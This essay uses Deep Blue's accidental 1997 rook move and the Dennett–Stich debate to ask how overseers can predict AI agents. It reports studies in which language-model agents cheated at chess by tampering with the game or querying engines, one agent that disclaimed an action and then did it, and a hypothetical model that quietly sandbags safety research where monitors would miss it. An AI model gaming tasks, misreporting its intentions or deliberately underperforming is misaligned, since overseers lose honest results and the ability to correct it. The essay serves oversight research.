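Deep Blue, playing black, was losing the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov. On move 44 it moved a rook to the far end of the board for no apparent reason. Kasparov advanced a pawn to within one square of promotion, and Deep Blue's team resigned. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, later told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had kept the program from settling on a move, so a fail-safe had picked one at random (*The Signal and the Noise*, 2012). For that move, Kasparov was playing something like RandomBlue, whose choice doesn't depend on which move is good.

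Campbell helped build the machine, so his account of the fault is good evidence. Kasparov's interpretation of the move is less certain. *Man vs Machine*, a history of the matches on Kasparov's own website, reports that the move puzzled him and that he attributed it to "superior intelligence", but it cites no statement by him to support this. It also reports Silver's theory that this belief led Kasparov to lose the second game. He resigned that game when, according to later analysis, he could have forced a draw by perpetual check. If he was convinced that the machine's calculations were complete, he would have had little reason to look for a draw it had missed.

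But players sometimes just overlook a draw. Kasparov also accused IBM of cheating in the second game, which doesn't fit well with a belief that the machine itself was brilliant. The interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) suggested that Kasparov may have made the opposite mistake and taken some of Deep Blue's strange moves for bugs. The story that a bug cost Kasparov the match is possible but poorly supported.

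Whatever Kasparov actually thought, it is possible to work out what a player in his position should have thought. Suppose there was a 1% chance beforehand that the program had a fault. A faulty program would play so odd a move 50% of the time, and a sound one 2% of the time. In 10,000 such positions, the program would be faulty in 100 and play an odd move in 50 of them. It would be sound in the other 9,900 and play an odd move in 198 of them. The chance that an odd move came from a fault is therefore

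50 / (50 + 198) = 0.20

After the move, a fault is 20 times as likely as before, but the program is still probably sound. Kasparov could reasonably have thought that the move probably had a reason behind it, but he should also have allowed for the 20% chance that it had none. A forecaster who simply assumes that the machine chooses rationally ignores that chance. Even a sound program can play an odd move for an ordinary reason, so the move may not reflect deep analysis.

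The answer depends heavily on the figures.

| Chance of a fault beforehand | Chance that a sound program plays so odd a move | Chance of a fault after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% | 57% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% |

The last row may be closest to the actual game, because Deep Blue was losing. If every move loses, a sound program has little reason to prefer one over another, so it is more likely to play one that looks pointless. An odd move in a lost position is therefore weak evidence of either a fault or genius.

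Campbell's experience supports a low starting figure for a well-tested program. While preparing Deep Blue, the team often took a move for a bug, investigated it at length and found that every other move was worse. He told the Computer History Museum that a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug", at least after the team had debugged the program. The program was not fully debugged in 1996. The final chips arrived three weeks before that year's match, and programming errors crashed the machine during play. The team changed the chips again for 1997.

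A good record doesn't rule out faults. Campbell recalled that a chess program could contain horrendous errors and still play reasonably, because its search made up for them. Kasparov could therefore have been right that Deep Blue was very strong, even if one of the moves he faced had no purpose.

### Stich's objection and Dennett's reply

If Kasparov did read a plan into the rook move, he made a mistake that is easy to make with the intentional stance. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, written some thirty years before this reprint, Stich (2011) objects that a method that assumes rationality can't predict or even describe ordinary errors. His example is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Dennett had written that when a forecast fails, people first revise the beliefs or goals they have ascribed, and only then question whether the person is rational. By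 that rule, Stich should first ask whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Instead, he assumes the boy isn't very good at sums yet.

Stich accepts that people look for hidden motives behind a mistake they can't imagine making themselves. He describes a factory worker, Otto, who must order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Suppose Otto sees the light, remembers the rule and does nothing. Nobody will accept the excuse that evacuating just never occurred to him, and people will start to suspect a sinister motive. Stich thinks this happens because we judge other people's reasoning against our own, not against an ideal, so we easily recognise the kinds of errors we make but may not see an unfamiliar one as an error.

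This fits the rook move well. A grandmaster knows how people blunder when they are tired or short of time, but no human opponent moves a rook because a fail-safe picked it. Campbell made a related point about good moves, comparing human judgment to a set of censors that rule out moves that make no sense. The censors nearly always work, but they have small gaps, and a program without them finds good moves that people never consider. So a player facing a machine sees both good moves and errors that no person would produce, and may find it hard to tell them apart.

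Dennett had already conceded part of Stich's objection. In a passage that Stich quotes, he wrote that intentional explanation cannot predict lapses because of what it presupposes. People do predict them, as when a chess spectator says that a player will forget about a knight as soon as the queen moves. Dennett answered that such forecasts rest on loose generalisations about human weakness, and that anyone who made them rigorous would be predicting from the design stance or the physical stance.

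Dennett also described how to adjust the intentional stance itself. *True Believers* recommends starting from perfect rationality and revising downward "as circumstances dictate", though it puts off the hard cases of irrationality. Elsewhere he agreed that people learn from experience how others go wrong, but held that they add this knowledge to a framework that still assumes rationality. Stich prefers this softer position to the view that errors fall outside intentional description, but he quotes an earlier passage in which Dennett was uneasy about it. Dennett thought that writing a permitted level of error into a theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that a legal game may include a limited number of illegal moves.

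Other philosophers were less worried. Cherniak (1981) argued in *Minimal Rationality* that a creature can have beliefs and desires even if it is well short of perfect at drawing conclusions.

An overseer doesn't need to settle which of them is right about belief, but does need to know how far to revise downward, and in what direction. A chess coach can predict that a beginner will forget the knight, having seen many beginners do it. A weaker overseer has few examples of a stronger system's errors and may not recognise them as errors. Some measures of goal-directedness treat errors as random noise. This can give a fair idea of how often a system goes wrong, but it doesn't help the overseer tell whether a particular baffling move is an error.

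Dennett's advice to fall back on the design stance would have worked for Deep Blue's team, but not for Kasparov, who saw only the move. While computing a move, the machine printed the line of play it predicted. During preparation, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin sent the team daily notes on moves he found suspicious, and the team traced each one to the search, the evaluation or a mistake by Benjamin. The same check on the 44th move, using a record of how the program had chosen it, would have shown that the move came from the fail-safe and not from the search, without anyone needing to understand the position.

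Campbell advised a player without such records to play reasonable moves and avoid modeling the computer at all. That is sensible for an opponent, who can find a good reply without knowing why the machine made its move. But an overseer who has to approve the move can't ignore the reasons for it so easily.

### Winning without playing chess

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues described the results in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in more than a third of its runs and DeepSeek's R1 in about a tenth, although nobody had suggested it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to tamper only after the researchers told them that normal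 play wouldn't work. A few of o1-preview's attempts succeeded.

An Elo forecast would have been badly wrong about those few games. If a language model is 2,000 points weaker than Stockfish, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^5), or about one in 100,000. But ratings measure how well players do when they make only legal moves. A forecaster who knew the model's goal and its exact strength at chess would still have very confidently predicted a loss.

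*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on ten kinds of tasks, including board games. The agents started from 30 winning positions in chess and 20 positions in Go. They had an hour and up to six fresh starts to beat a strong engine, which the researchers presented as another AI model. The researchers instructed the agents to win and explained that the tournament was meant to evaluate their own playing ability. They didn't explicitly forbid help from an engine, and they left a way to get it where the agents might find it.

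An agent counted as cheating if it tried to get moves from an engine or to alter the game directly, whether or not the attempt worked. Looking around and noticing the opportunity didn't count. The table shows how often each agent cheated in the board games and its average score across all ten kinds of tasks.

| Agent | Board games | All ten kinds of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
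| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

All nine agents had the same instructions and the same stated goal, yet their cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Knowing that an agent was trying to win at chess would barely have helped a forecaster predict whether it would cheat. An agent's cheating rate on one kind of task was also a poor predictor of its rate on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in the board games but had one of the highest average cheating rates overall. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in only 2% of the board games but did so every time it had to prepare business documents for a client.

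The rates also changed with details unrelated to how much an agent wants to win. Phan and colleagues ran some of the models with a general-purpose set of tools instead of the developer's own. Muse Spark's rate in the board games rose from 50% to 94% and GPT-6 Astra's from 25% to 58%, while Kimi K3's fell by more than half.

Wording also had a large effect. Phan and colleagues repeated a separate chess test whose original instructions said the aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. GPT-6 Astra asked an engine for moves in 90% of 20 games, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 30%. When the researchers changed one sentence so that the aim became to measure chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%.

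Phan and colleagues think the original sentence left the agents unsure what people wanted, because no agent can beat the best engines by its own play, and so some of what looks like cheating is a reasonable guess about an impossible request. That explanation is much weaker for the main experiment, where the agents started from winning positions and the instructions explained what the games were for. It is weaker still for agents that kept cheating after an explicit warning. When the researchers added "Don't cheat!" to the chess instructions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped cheating entirely, but Muse Spark still cheated in 20% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87%.

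Before the test, "it will try to win" was the natural description of the goal, and it came true. One could also object that the forecaster was wrong about the goal, because perhaps these agents wanted a recorded win while the people running the test wanted an honest one. As with the mouse that might want cheese or just anything yellow, one can always turn a surprise about means into a surprise about goals by describing the goal in more detail. But this is easy only in hindsight. To rule out cheating in advance, a forecaster would have had to think of each way to cheat and add a clause to exclude it.

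### Why a novice can set limits on an engine

In his articles for Arbital, Yudkowsky calls a system cognitively uncontainable if its overseers can't hold all of its possible options in their minds. The overseers may then fail to predict what it will do because they never thought of the option it chooses.

A chess engine is a mild case because a novice who can't tell which move Stockfish will play can still list every legal move, of which there are at most 218 in any position. The novice also knows that each move changes only the board, and that the game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. Even a novice who plays badly can rely on these limits, because they come from how the engine is connected to the world.

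An agent with access to files and online services has no fixed list of possible actions. It can send almost any text as a command, and the effect depends on the software that receives it. In the board games, Phan and colleagues had switched off web browsing, direct control of the computer and delegation to other agents, but an agent could still get help from an engine through a remaining tool. The researchers knew about that route because they had put it there, but people overseeing ordinary work seldom know every open route.

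More capable agents may also find more of these routes. On four other kinds of tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities than three newer agents, and took fewer of those they found. This comparison involves only a few models, which differ in many ways besides capability. Still, an overseer who has watched one model use its tools harmlessly for months should be careful about assuming that its successor will notice only the same options.

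A low score on the benchmark is limited evidence for the same reason. An agent with a low score ignored the opportunities the researchers had planted, but it might have taken one they never thought of.

Asking an agent what it intends to do isn't a reliable substitute. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted work, because using it would misrepresent its own abilities, and then opened the file in its next action. Across the benchmark, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 75% of cases, compared with 62% for the rest. The two groups may have faced different tasks, so the suspicion needn't have caused the difference, but it didn't stop the cheating.

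Arbital also describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which people wouldn't understand why a strategy works even after seeing it. A medieval craftsman could follow the plans for an air conditioner and still be surprised when cold air came out. By contrast, anyone who reads the record of a chess game can see when the agent cheated by asking an engine for a move. Comparing each action with a short list of permitted ones would therefore have caught the cheating. Phan and colleagues measured it in much the same way, by having a language model review what the agents did.

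Letting the agent only submit moves would be safer still, and would give the overseer the same firm limits that a novice has with Stockfish. That is easy in chess, but most people use agents because they can work with files and other software.

A win can sometimes be evidence of cheating. If a model with a one in 100,000 chance of beating Stockfish by playing fairly wins, it probably cheated. This check would have worked on the successful attempts in Palisade's study. It would have been much less useful in the newer experiment, because the agents started from winning positions and an honest win was quite possible.

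### Worse work on safety research

An overseer may investigate when a model unexpectedly succeeds, but an unexpected failure is easier to accept as a lack of ability. For example, a model asked to help with safety research might sometimes give up on solutions that work or report obstacles that don't exist, without telling the overseer that it is doing less than it could.

The overseer could test for this with matched coding tasks whose instructions describe the work as safety research in one version and as research to make AI more capable in the other. Suppose the model completes 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, while an earlier model does equally well in both. The earlier model's results would suggest that the safety wording doesn't itself make the tasks harder.

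Anyone who assumed the model was trying to do all its assigned work as well as it could would expect no gap. From its results on capabilities research, they would forecast 16% for safety research, but the model would complete only 10%, over a third fewer items than forecast. If they saw only the safety results, they would probably conclude that 10% was the best it could do, and so mistake something like a purpose for a lack of skill. Kasparov may have made the opposite error when he saw a purpose in a fault.

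A single failure gives an overseer almost no help in telling the two apart. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is holding back on a safety task. A model that held back would fail an item 90% of the time, and one that did its best would fail 84% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the model is holding back is

(0.1 × 0.90) / (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.84) = 0.106

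A single failure raises the probability that the model is holding back from 10% to less than 11%. In the Deep Blue example, an odd move was 25 times as likely from a faulty program as from a sound one, so one move was strong evidence of a fault. Here a failure is only 1.07 times as likely if the model is holding back, because hard research tasks usually fail anyway. By the usual statistical standards, an overseer would need nearly 500 graded items in each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 16%. They would need even more if items from the same task tended to succeed or fail together.

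Suppose also that the model does worst on tasks it expresses ethical doubts about. An open refusal would be easier to deal with, because the overseer could change the task, explain it or give it to someone else. Poor work that looks like an honest attempt could lead the overseer to abandon a good idea.

That pattern wouldn't prove that the doubts caused the drop. The model might be acting on an aim of its own, or training might have given it a habit of trying less hard on work that raises certain concerns. But a consistent difference between matched tasks would be hard to explain as random error, and under either explanation it would be wrong to assume that the model always does its best.

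Monitors could easily miss this behaviour. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions will find little when a model gives up early or offers a plausible excuse, because honest researchers also abandon approaches and run into obstacles. The monitor would have to know the research well to judge whether a solution was worth pursuing, which is hardest when the model is more capable than the monitor.

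The matched comparison could catch the failure without such expertise. The overseer only has to give the model the same work under two descriptions and count the successes, so the check can still work across a wide capability gap. It needs tasks that someone can grade, enough of them to show a difference, and a good guess about what the model is responding to. An overseer who had already seen odd behaviour in safety research would know which part of the description to change. If the model held back equally under both descriptions, or recognised the comparison and behaved the same way throughout, the success counts would not differ and the model would look less capable than it was.
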